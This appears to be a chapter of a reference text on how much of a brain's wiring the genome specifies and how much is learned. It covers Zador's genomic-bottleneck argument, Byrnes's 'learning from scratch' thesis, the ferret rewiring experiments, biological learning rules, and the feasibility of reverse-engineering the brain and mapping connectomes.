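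No current theory lets us derive a language model's features, its algorithms or how it will treat unusual cases from its training recipe. The best predictions at this level are conditional. An architecture that makes multiplication hard favours the Pizza algorithm over the Clock algorithm, and when the training data fit two rules equally well, separately trained copies of a model will probably disagree. McCoy and colleagues could have used this reasoning to decide to test BERT on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, but they still had to train and test all 100 copies to find out which ones got those sentences right.

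## What the genome specifies in a brain and what is learned

The training recipe of an artificial network is written by people, and anyone can read it if they publish it. The brain has no written recipe, and the closest thing to one is the genome, the DNA an animal inherits. Most parts of a training recipe have a rough counterpart in animals. The learning rule corresponds to the rules by which *synapses*, the connections between neurons, strengthen or weaken. The architecture corresponds to the plan of which brain areas connect to which. Reward and error signals serve some of the functions of the loss, and experience supplies the data.

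The starting weights fit less well, because in microgpt they are random and useless, whereas an animal's brain already has a vast number of connections at birth, some of which may be useful straight away. Those useful connections resemble learned content, except that the species acquired them over many generations. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) describes an outer loop in which evolution changes the genome and, nested within it, an inner loop in which each animal learns during its life. Training an artificial network from random weights has to do the work of both loops, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

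Development comes between the two loops and further blurs the distinction between them. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, treat everything from the embryo to childhood learning as one process that decodes the genome. They use the term *developmental compression* for cases in which the body or the environment supplies information that the genome would otherwise have to contain. For example, blood vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, so the genome does not list their positions.

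### The genome and the synapses in bits

DNA has four kinds of base pair, so each pair holds log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Estimating the bits needed to list a brain's synapses requires more assumptions. Zador assumes a brain of 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and counts the bits it would take to specify the target neuron of every synapse.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits | 6 billion bits, or 750 MB |
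| Synapses | 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Bits to name one target | log₂ 10¹¹ | About 37 |
| List of all synapses | 10¹⁴ × 37 bits | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 TB |
| List divided by genome | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ / 6 × 10⁹ | About 600,000 |

Zador puts the gap at at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than these figures give. Other estimates are close. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the list for the cortex alone takes up about 260 terabytes. A press release about their work, reprinted by SciTechDaily, describes 400,000-fold compression.

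The list would be far longer than the genome even under quite different assumptions. It records only which neurons connect, and adding the strength of each synapse would take a few more bits per synapse. But neurons mostly connect to neurons nearby. If each had only 10,000 possible partners, naming a target would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be some 220,000 times as long as the genome. Even with a single bit per synapse, it would be 17,000 times as long as the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body.

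A small animal's genome has enough room to specify which neurons connect. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million. The wiring is much the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

### What the genomic bottleneck proves

The *genomic bottleneck* is this mismatch between a small genome and a large brain. A human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, but this does not mean that experience must supply the rest.

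If 10¹¹ neurons were arranged in a grid and each connected to its four nearest neighbours, a list of the connections would take nearly two terabytes, but the rule that produces them fits in one sentence. Development can use richer rules of the same kind, such as connecting neurons whose surface molecules match or repeating one small circuit many times. The earlier examples of cellular automata showed how intricate the output of a short rule can be.

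If each neuron's thousand partners were chosen at random, the wiring would almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of connections. It would then contain far more information than the genome, even though the brain had learned nothing. As with trained networks, the shortest description of a brain's wiring cannot be much longer than those of the genome, the animal's experience and the chance events of its development combined. If the wiring contains more than the genome's 750 megabytes, the excess comes from experience or chance, and the arithmetic does not show how much comes from each.

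In *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, Khan and Venkatesan (2024) predict that animals with a tighter genomic bottleneck will be more adaptable after birth because "learning must compensate for what cannot be pre-specified". They overlook that developmental rules and chance could also determine what the genome does not specify.

The genome is also small only compared with a list of the brain's synapses. It is about 2,000 times as long as nanochat's code. Its 750 megabytes would be enough to store everything that a language model with six billion weights has learned, at 1 bit per weight. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but the rest could still hold a great deal of inherited knowledge if development can turn it into connections.

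### Zador's case for innate structure

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He begins with how little time animals have to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. One image-recognition system of the 2010s trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, without sleeping, would need almost four months to get as many answers. Some researchers concluded that animals must have a much better way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador thinks even such a method would be too slow for the colt and the spider.

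Deer mice provide more direct evidence. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they cannot have copied the design.

Evolution should also favour innate abilities. Suppose one species reaches 98 percent of its adult performance at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, more of the first species will survive that month and reproduce. The advantage disappears when the environment changes faster than the species can evolve. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

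In Zador's view, the genome supplies a scaffold and experience fills it in. Rats have *place cells*, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps seems innate, but each map depends on the place. Face recognition may be similar. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight, but they have to learn to recognize individuals.

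The essay was published in 2019, and its remarks about how far machines lag behind a four-year-old in language are out of date. The animal evidence, which doesn't depend on those remarks, shows that many behaviours are innate. It doesn't show which parts of the brain produce them, or how 750 megabytes could specify a circuit for something as particular as building a web.

### A small network that writes the weights of a larger one

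Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a short description can specify a network that works before it learns anything. Simple wiring rules can produce a grid, but a grid does not recognise digits, so the team used a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a larger one, the "brain".

Every neuron in the large network has a ten-digit binary label, which plays the role of the molecules on a real neuron's surface. For a neuron that receives one pixel, the label gives the pixel's position. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running the small network once for every pair produces all the large network's weights.

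Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's output. (In the image-recognition experiment with nine layers, the replacement is only partial at first.)
4. Repeat, 500 times in the image experiments.

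The small network has too few weights to store each of the large network's weights separately, so it has to encode regularities among them. In the test, the small network generates the large network's weights, and the large network performs the task without further training. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary network of the same design. With random weights, either network would be right about 10 percent of the time.

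| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before learning | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

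In the first row, 1,973 numbers were enough to specify a network that reads most digits. For the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to that of a trained network even at about 3,500-fold compression.

Both the arrangement of the weights and their typical size mattered. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, the digit network started at chance but then learned much faster than usual. Without shuffling, the photograph network started ahead of an ordinary network but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level.

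Compression sometimes preserved what was useful for other tasks. Starting from a compressed version of a network trained on photographs helped with learning to read house numbers as much as starting from the full version, with 92 times fewer parameters. Copying only the first layer worked better in compressed form, reaching 50 percent correct after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed layer. But starting from a compressed network trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes.

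These experiments show that useful innate wiring can pass through a narrow bottleneck, but the networks are far simpler than a brain. The 1,000-fold compression of a digit-recognition network is far short of the 600,000-fold gap, and it is possible partly because the large network has many more weights than the task needs. Shuvaev and colleagues note that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because distinguishing more neurons only requires longer labels. This makes much greater compression conceivable, but does not show whether the resulting wiring would work well.

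The training also passes what each large network has learned directly back to the genome, while animals do not write their experience into their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that this is biologically unrealistic but argue that natural selection has a similar effect in the long run. The content of the digit genome came from 60,000 images, just as a real genome reflects what helped or killed an animal's ancestors.

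### Reservoirs and chance

The bottleneck can also provide a structure that later learning builds on. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) studied *reservoirs*, which are networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training changes only the connections that produce the output. The networks receive a stream of ones and zeros. In the harder of two tasks, the networks must report whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to a limit that gradually rises.

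The researchers trained one module of 20 to 80 neurons and added a copy of it each time the limit rose. They could not copy the connections between modules, so one version of the network learned them directly, and the other got them from a small generating network that takes the positions of two neurons and the number of the module. For sequences of up to 40 digits and modules of 80 neurons, the direct method must set about 243,000 connections. The generating network has roughly 3,000 parameters, going by its dimensions, and the version that used it solved equally difficult tasks.

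The generated wiring was also more regular. The connections into one module correlated with those into the next at 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. When Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to the connections, the generated networks were more robust than the directly trained ones if their modules were small. With larger modules, both kinds were robust. However, some generating networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting weights.

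This is a weaker test of innate ability than Shuvaev's, because the readout connections were still trained throughout. Backpropagation trained the generating network on the task itself, so "evolution" here is also gradient descent.

In both studies, a given genome always produces the same wiring. Real development involves chance, and *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) includes it. In its model, the genome specifies probabilities for the strength of synapses between cell types, and each brain's wiring is a random sample from them. Two animals with the same genome therefore have different wiring before either has learned anything.

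### What "learning from scratch" means

The most specific proposal for dividing the brain comes from Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay first published in 2022, Byrnes (2026) argues that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume *learns from scratch*. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its output at first helps the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial network with random starting weights and a blank memory stick both meet this definition.

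Byrnes puts three structures in this category:

- The cortex, in a broad sense that includes the hippocampus.
- The striatum, which lies beneath the cortex. Together they make up about 80 percent of the brain.
- The cerebellum, at the back of the head, which makes up about another 10 percent.

The brainstem and the hypothalamus, by contrast, work from birth. Byrnes calls them the steering subsystem because they also send training signals to the rest of the brain. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* connects this division to the earlier idea that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, each of which trains part of the cortex in what the animal needs to learn.

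The 90 percent is a share of volume, so it does not mean that 90 percent of behaviour is learned or that the remaining 10 percent is unimportant. In 2024, Byrnes lowered the figure from 96 percent after deciding that the thalamus and a region called the pallidum did not clearly belong on the list.

The claim differs from the idea of a blank slate. Byrnes assumes that the genome specifies learning rules, an architecture and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age. These could be complicated. Even 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit the definition. Built-in biases fit it too. A convolutional network with random weights is strongly biased towards patterns that can appear anywhere in an image, but it cannot recognise anything until it is trained.

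A learned behaviour can also be innate in the everyday sense. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but cannot produce one. The rest of its brain learns to sing by trial and error, and every bird of the species ends up with the right song. Some lasting changes in the brain, however, are not learning from scratch. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins, but it stores something closer to a single running score than to a body of knowledge.

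Byrnes's disagreement with Zador is essentially about which of Shuvaev's digit networks the cortex resembles. Byrnes is wrong if it resembles the network that was 94 percent correct before learning, and right if it resembles the shuffled network, which started at chance but learned unusually fast. In the second case, the genome would still matter a great deal. The size of the genome is compatible with both possibilities. Byrnes complains that Zador's essay never considers whether the cortex and the brainstem might differ in this respect.

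A reader commenting on the essay questions the definition, because a brain could be said to start when its first synapses form, when the surplus ones have disappeared, or at birth. Learning may begin in the womb, and waves of spontaneous activity in the retina may serve as practice images before the eyes open. Byrnes accepts that "useless at birth" is therefore an oversimplification. He proposes asking instead whether a program that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, could be a learning-from-scratch algorithm.

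### Newborns and random wiring

If Byrnes is right, any useful behaviour that a newborn hasn't learned must come from outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. This is plausible because the brainstem has its own circuits for vision and movement. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. They also think that researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

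Experiments with infants are hard to interpret. Babies stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music as well as at adults who stick out theirs, so the newborn imitation that many books report may not be imitation. An ability that appears at three months may be learned, since a baby of that age has been awake for about four million seconds. The preference for faces that the monkeys showed at first sight is stronger evidence of something innate, but it could equally come from the brainstem or the cortex.

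Byrnes's more unusual argument is about *granule cells*, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in a great many ways. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Byrnes thinks that exactly which granule cell receives which nearby signal is random. The genome has little room to specify this wiring, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells. If the wiring is random, evolution could not build in what each granule cell's output means, so the neurons that receive that output can use it only after learning.

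This definition works best for the cerebellum and the fly. The reader who questioned it doubts that it applies to the cortex, where connections between layers follow specific patterns. Animals whose eyelids were kept shut from before their eyes first opened still have neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. It would also make sense for evolution to provide edge detectors, since eyes have always had edges to detect.

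These neurons are good evidence against the idea that the cortex's wiring is random throughout, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's view. Simple rules that depend on activity can organise such cells without any images, and the retina's spontaneous waves could supply the activity. Also, a neuron that responds most to one angle does not by itself help an animal do anything. Baek and colleagues found units that responded most to faces in an artificial network with random weights, even though the network could not recognise anyone.

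Byrnes has spent years trying to explain facts about the brain on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, and he reports that he keeps finding satisfying explanations. He gives this more weight than his other evidence for the assumption. It is a reason for him to continue, but others cannot easily check it, and other theorists could say the same of rival assumptions. He is unsure how many neuroscientists would agree with him, partly because few of them ask the question in this form.

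### Does the whole cortex use one learning rule?

The cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. If every part of it runs roughly the same algorithm, the differences between these abilities must come mostly from what each part receives and learns, much as one transformer design can learn text, images or music. Cortical uniformity would therefore be strong evidence that the cortex learns from scratch. However, the cortex could also learn from scratch without being uniform, if different areas used different learning algorithms.

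The most famous evidence comes from surgery on newborn ferrets, done before the connections from the thalamus, the brain's relay station, had reached the cortex. As *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains, the surgeons destroyed one normal target of the nerves from the eye and cut the auditory input to the thalamus. Nerves from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

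When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex had neurons that responded to edges at particular angles and to movement in particular directions, as neurons in the visual cortex do. These neurons were arranged in a map by angle across the surface of the auditory cortex, and the connections within it had come to resemble those of the visual cortex. In a later experiment, the ferrets learned to tell lights from sounds using the rewired pathway. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced their ability to report the lights, but not their ability to report the sounds.

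*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* goes too far in concluding that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal, and *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* reports that the rewired part of the thalamus kept its usual arrangement of cells.

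Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue more fundamentally that no area of the cortex ever takes on a truly new function, even early in life. To count as reorganised, an area would have to receive a new input, perform a computation it does not normally perform, and use it in behaviour. The ferrets had to detect a light, which does not require the map of angles. Makin and Krakauer think that the auditory cortex processed an unusual input using a general ability to detect signals.

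Their objection undermines the idea that experience can give any cortical area any job, but it leaves uniformity largely intact. They quote the ferret researchers' explanation that the primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations" on whatever input they receive. If that is why auditory cortex can handle images, it has much in common with visual cortex.

Later cases of apparent takeover are open to the same dispute. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 132 neurons in three ferrets that had lost most of their hearing when young. In the ferrets' main auditory areas, 72 percent of neurons responded to touch, compared with 1 percent in hearing ferrets. These responses could come from new connections or from existing ones that had been too weak to notice. In a recent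 experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe, a stroke destroyed the patch of mouse cortex devoted to one whisker. Neighbouring neurons that already responded to that whisker became more responsive to it, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers. Other neighbouring neurons did not switch to it. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* shows that researchers are still arguing over the visual cortex of blind people, which responds to sound and touch.

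Parts of the cortex also differ in their number of layers, from three to more than six, and in the shape of their neurons, the genes they use and their connections. In 2016, Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 cortical areas. Siletti and colleagues (2023) sorted more than three million cell nuclei from human brains into 461 clusters by which genes were active, and found especially high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. The great diversity in the brainstem fits Byrnes's division well, because evolution would have had to build the brainstem circuit by circuit. The 180 cortical areas are harder to reconcile with the idea that the cortex is uniform.

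Byrnes compares the areas of the cortex to one algorithm with different settings and architecture in different places. As evidence, he points out that three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex, which would be strange if the two ran unrelated algorithms. But the more differences count as settings, the less the claim rules out. Hardly anyone now defends the view that the cortex is completely uniform. Jeff Hawkins, one of the best-known advocates of a common cortical algorithm, says only that the areas have a huge amount in common.

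### Learning rules that neurons could use

Neurons cannot use backpropagation in its standard form, although its success in artificial networks makes it the obvious candidate for a common rule. In the chain of two weights from the beginning of this reference, the first weight's gradient of −8 depended on the second weight, which was 1. In a brain, that second weight would be the strength of a later synapse. Signals cross an ordinary synapse in only one direction, so the error would have to return by another route with exactly matching strengths. Neuroscientists call the need for this match the *weight transport problem*. If the return route had a strength of −1 instead of 1, the gradient would be +8 and the first weight would move the wrong way.

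Biological rules avoid the problem by using only what is available at the synapse. The simplest is Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together:

change = step size × input activity × output activity

A *three-factor rule* multiplies this by a third signal, such as reward or error, that reaches many synapses at once. If the network has a single layer of adjustable connections, an error signal is enough for learning very close to gradient descent. The network with one weight had an input of 2 and an output 2 below its target. Multiplying the input by the error and a step size of 0.2 gives 0.8, which moves the weight from 0.5 to 1.3, the same result as gradient descent.

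| Rule | What changes a synapse | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | Activity on both sides | Widely accepted as part of how the cortex changes, but uses no information about errors |
| Three-factor | Activity on both sides and a shared signal | Easy for neurons to implement with one adjustable layer |
| Backpropagation | Error traced back through all later weights | Trains large artificial networks, but impossible for neurons in its standard form |
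| Approximations to backpropagation | Error or target that arrives by a separate route | Many proposals and no consensus |

Studies of songbirds provide some evidence for a third signal. In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues found neurons in the songbird brainstem that release dopamine according to how well the bird has just sung. These neurons connect specifically to the areas that control singing.

The biological learning rules are at least as simple as backpropagation, and Hebbian learning can be written on one line. But backpropagation is so short that simplicity hardly helps to choose between them. It is also unclear how many such rules a brain combines and what else it needs to make them work.

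It is harder to explain how a brain could train many layers in a row. *Target propagation* gives each layer its own target instead of a gradient. Another proposal, from DeepMind and several neuroscientists, relies on the branches of neurons and on the small neurons between them. The reader who criticised Byrnes's account of the cortex found this proposal elegant and thought Byrnes too dismissive of such work. Byrnes suspects that evolution often arrived at a simpler solution. A wide layer of randomly wired granule cells, followed by one layer that learns, has some of the advantages of two adjustable layers without passing errors through both. A reservoir with a trained readout works on much the same principle.

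We cannot tell which learning rule the cortex uses from the features it develops. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* reports that many different learning algorithms develop cortex-like features when trained on suitable sensory data. We would therefore expect almost any of them to produce the edge detectors found in a ferret's rewired auditory cortex.

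## Reverse-engineering a brain versus designing a learning algorithm

Nobody yet knows which learning rule the cortex uses. How much this matters depends on the goal, because "reverse-engineering the brain" can mean several projects.

- *Explaining* a brain means working out what all its circuits compute and how they do it.
- *Copying* a brain means scanning one individual's brain in enough detail to run it as a simulation.
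- *Extracting* the brain's learning algorithm means finding the rules and the anatomical plan by which brains learn, and writing them as a program.

The alternative to all of these is *designing* a learning algorithm, which means looking for any program that learns well, whether or not brains work that way.

| Project | Learned content | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | People have to understand it | People have to understand it |
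| Copying | The scan has to capture it, but nobody has to understand it | The copy needs it to keep learning |
| Extracting | Not needed | People have to find the brain's own rule |
| Designing | Not needed | Any rule that works will do |

Copying a brain is like duplicating a file of weights, which anyone can do without knowing what the weights mean. Extracting the brain's learning algorithm or designing a new one doesn't require copying the learned content, but the resulting program starts out knowing nothing and needs data, or something like a childhood.

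### Byrnes's argument

Steve Byrnes's 2020 essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* compares explaining the brain with extracting its algorithms. Byrnes thinks that most of the human brain learns from scratch. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. By "brain-inspired", Byrnes means a program that copies or reinvents the brain's high-level algorithms, not one that simulates neurons.

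1. Brains probably do some useful things through mechanisms that nobody will manage to work out in practice.
2. If a circuit does something useful, people can still find out what it achieves and why that helps, and can write ordinary code that achieves the same.
3. This is especially true of the cortex, which is a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict and to act.
4. Building a brain-like intelligence is therefore far easier than understanding the brain.

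Byrnes presents these as intuitions and does not claim to have proved them.

### Circuits that nobody can explain

Byrnes supports the first premise with an experiment that Adrian Thompson published in 1996. Thompson used simulated evolution, rather than an engineer, to configure a reprogrammable chip. The resulting circuit did a job that seemed impossible with only 37 logic gates. It behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical, and it did not use all its transistors as on-off switches. Some of its parts seemed to influence one another through electromagnetic fields or the power supply.

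Biological evolution works on messier parts than transistors. Byrnes suspects that neurons have dozens of side effects, and that evolution sometimes uses these effects.

The *stomatogastric ganglion*, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters that produces rhythms, suggests how hard it can be to reverse-engineer even a small circuit. Biologists have mapped its connections and studied it for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how it works. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals. Byrnes takes this example from the book *The Idea of the Brain* and says that he did not check the research behind it. The book also describes a dispute, more than half a century old, over which of two models explains how cells in the eye detect motion. Even a 2017 map of the connections in a fruit fly's motion circuit did not settle it.

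These cases show that explanation is hard, which is all Byrnes claims. They do not show that it is impossible. The report of Thompson's experiment contains no attempt to explain the circuit, and networks that do modular multiplication also looked messy until someone put the numbers in a better order.

Open questions in two of Byrnes's mathematical examples have since been answered. The Busy Beaver problem is to find how much a program of a given tiny size can write before it stops. In 2020 nobody knew the answer for size five, and mathematicians found it in 2024. The Riemann hypothesis describes a pattern that people had observed for 150 years without knowing why it holds. Byrnes expected that an explanation existed, and a proof found with AI settled the question in November 2026.

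### What a circuit achieves

The second premise makes the argument optimistic. The lobster's thirty neurons produce a rhythm, however complicated they are, and Byrnes can produce one with a single line of Python. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly argued that artificial ears do most of what natural ears do without simulating all their biology. Byrnes reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so a useful circuit should have a purpose that people can state.

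This premise does not hold for every useful circuit. A circuit that has learned to recognise balloons is useful and its purpose is easy to state, but nobody could write it by hand without including much of what it has learned about balloons. The premise is much more plausible for circuits that do something general, such as keeping time or deciding when a synapse should change, and extracting a learning algorithm requires only circuits of this kind.

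Byrnes makes an exception for the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks instincts reside. Evolution might have kept an instinct because it helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in only 499, and there would be no simple way to state that instinct's purpose.

There is also a practical difficulty. Researchers can see a lobster's stomach move rhythmically, but they have to infer the purpose of a circuit deep inside the cortex from measurements. One experiment tested how well their usual methods do this on a machine that people already understand.

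### Could neuroscience explain a microprocessor?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of all its 3,510 transistors, which let Jonas and Kording simulate it exactly and record everything that happened in it. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours, and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

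| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped every game | Transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
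| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator on the registers | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about the computation |

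The removal experiment shows how such results can mislead. Removing any one of 385 transistors stopped some games but not others. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong.

None of the methods came close to revealing what electrical engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, changes a stored number or memory, and then fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording had all the data, so missing data cannot explain the failure.

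The test was harsh in some ways. The simulation covered only the games starting up, so it never used much of what the chip can do. If the chip had repeated a single calculation, removing transistors might have revealed more. Brains also differ greatly from processors, and newer methods might do better. For example, swapping Texas for California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku tested a specific hypothesis and revealed more than a catalogue of removals would have. Jonas and Kording also think a theory of the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test once someone had proposed the right one.

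The study's results are more encouraging for copying. The simulated chip could run real games, and the people who traced its wires did not need to understand the games' code. A complete wiring map was enough because every transistor responds to its inputs in a known way. Neurons are far more varied, and a map of their connections does not show how each one responds.

### Is there one algorithm to find?

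The third premise, that the cortex is fairly uniform, has mixed support, as the dispute over the rewired ferrets showed. Byrnes adds that any process that helps the cortex do its job must improve its predictions, its models or its search for good actions, which gives researchers a short list of purposes to consider.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, by contrast, argued that intelligence comes from many different mechanisms. He pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions with different structures and wrote that "The trick is that there is no trick". On this view, reverse-engineering intelligence would mean working out the mechanisms one by one. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, argues that different structures can still arise from common principles, just as gravity explains the very different movements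 of comets and planets.

Nielsen also estimates how much there is to find. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, which hold 250 million bits. If half of these bits concern the brain, the difference between the two brains takes 125 million bits to describe, or about 16 megabytes. That is about 43 times as long as nanochat's code, but specialists might be able to understand it collectively.

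The estimate depends on where the interesting principles are. Nielsen guesses that most of them lie in the DNA that separates us from chimpanzees. Byrnes thinks that a patch of human cortex performs much the same calculation as a patch of rat cortex, and that people have more of it, with suitable connections and signals from the rest of the brain. If Byrnes is right, the algorithm is mostly in the DNA that we share with other mammals, and the 16 megabytes are a poor guide to its length.

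Nielsen recommends working as if a simple algorithm existed, because optimists try more things. But he doubts that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that produces intelligence. Microgpt's 200 lines make his doubt look less justified, although today's large language models need far more code and data.

### Worms and people

Byrnes concludes from the argument that the "key operating principles" of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with about 100 neurons. Any quirk of the worm's neurons could be an accident, or it could help the worm in a situation that comes up once every five generations. Nobody could tell which without knowing every way the worm's nervous system helps it survive and reproduce. Human intelligence, by contrast, is a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool.

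A commenter objected that this argument works only if "key operating principles" means algorithms for people but every cause and effect, down to the molecules, for the worm. The commenter argued that if either meaning is applied to both, the human brain is far harder.

Byrnes agreed that the worm would be easier to understand in a like-for-like comparison, and he added a note to the essay clarifying that he had meant to compare explaining how a nervous system produces a particular set of abilities with explaining everything that evolution built into it. The comparison therefore shows nothing special about worms or people. Working out how a worm flees from danger should still be much easier than working out how people learn to speak. The narrower claim, that extracting one ability requires less than explaining a whole nervous system, still holds and is all the argument needs.

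It also does not establish how long extraction would take. In 2020 Byrnes reported a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that a vague understanding of the cortex would lead to AGI within a few decades. He acknowledged that many neuroscientists, who know far more about the brain than he does, expect understanding it to take centuries. He suggested that they have the larger task in mind.

### Studying how the brain learns

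If learned content has no short description, neuroscientists may get further by studying how the brain acquires it. Lillicrap and Kording recommend this change of focus and suggest how existing methods could serve it:

- Researchers who study behaviour can ask how learning changes an animal's choices.
- Those who record neurons can ask which loss, architecture and learning process would have produced the responses they see, or look for the learning signals themselves.
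- Those who map connections can concentrate on large-scale anatomy and repeated small circuits, which genes probably specify, instead of on exactly which neuron connects to which.
- Those who use optogenetics, a method of switching neurons on and off with light, can interfere with the signals that drive learning.
- Molecular biologists can study how synapses change rather than how they transmit signals.

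The advice suits anyone who wants to extract the learning algorithm. But recordings of mature neurons may not reveal much about it, since many learning rules produce similar edge detectors. Byrnes noted in reply to a comment that behavioural experiments have a similar problem. Experiments on adults mostly measure what they have learned, and those on infants mostly measure innate reactions, so neither isolates the learning algorithm.

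Some purposes still require studying the learned content. A doctor who wants to know why a patient can no longer recognise faces, or an engineer who wants to copy a brain, needs details that are not in the learning rule.

### The largest wiring maps

Since Lillicrap and Kording wrote their paper, maps of brain connections, or *connectomes*, have grown quickly. In 2020, researchers published a checked map of half a female fruit fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest connectome so far by number of neurons.

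The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) sorts the male fly's neurons into 11,691 types, an average of about 14 neurons per type. Researchers can now compare whole maps from different flies. The genome probably specifies the wiring that two maps share, while differences may come from sex, experience or chance.

A complete map of the human brain is still far out of reach. Mapping the male fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, around 516,000 times as many, so mapping it at the same rate per neuron would take almost 23 million years of labour. Better software should reduce this a great deal, since much of the work is correcting the computer's mistakes, but the software would have to do nearly all the checking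 itself to make a human map feasible.

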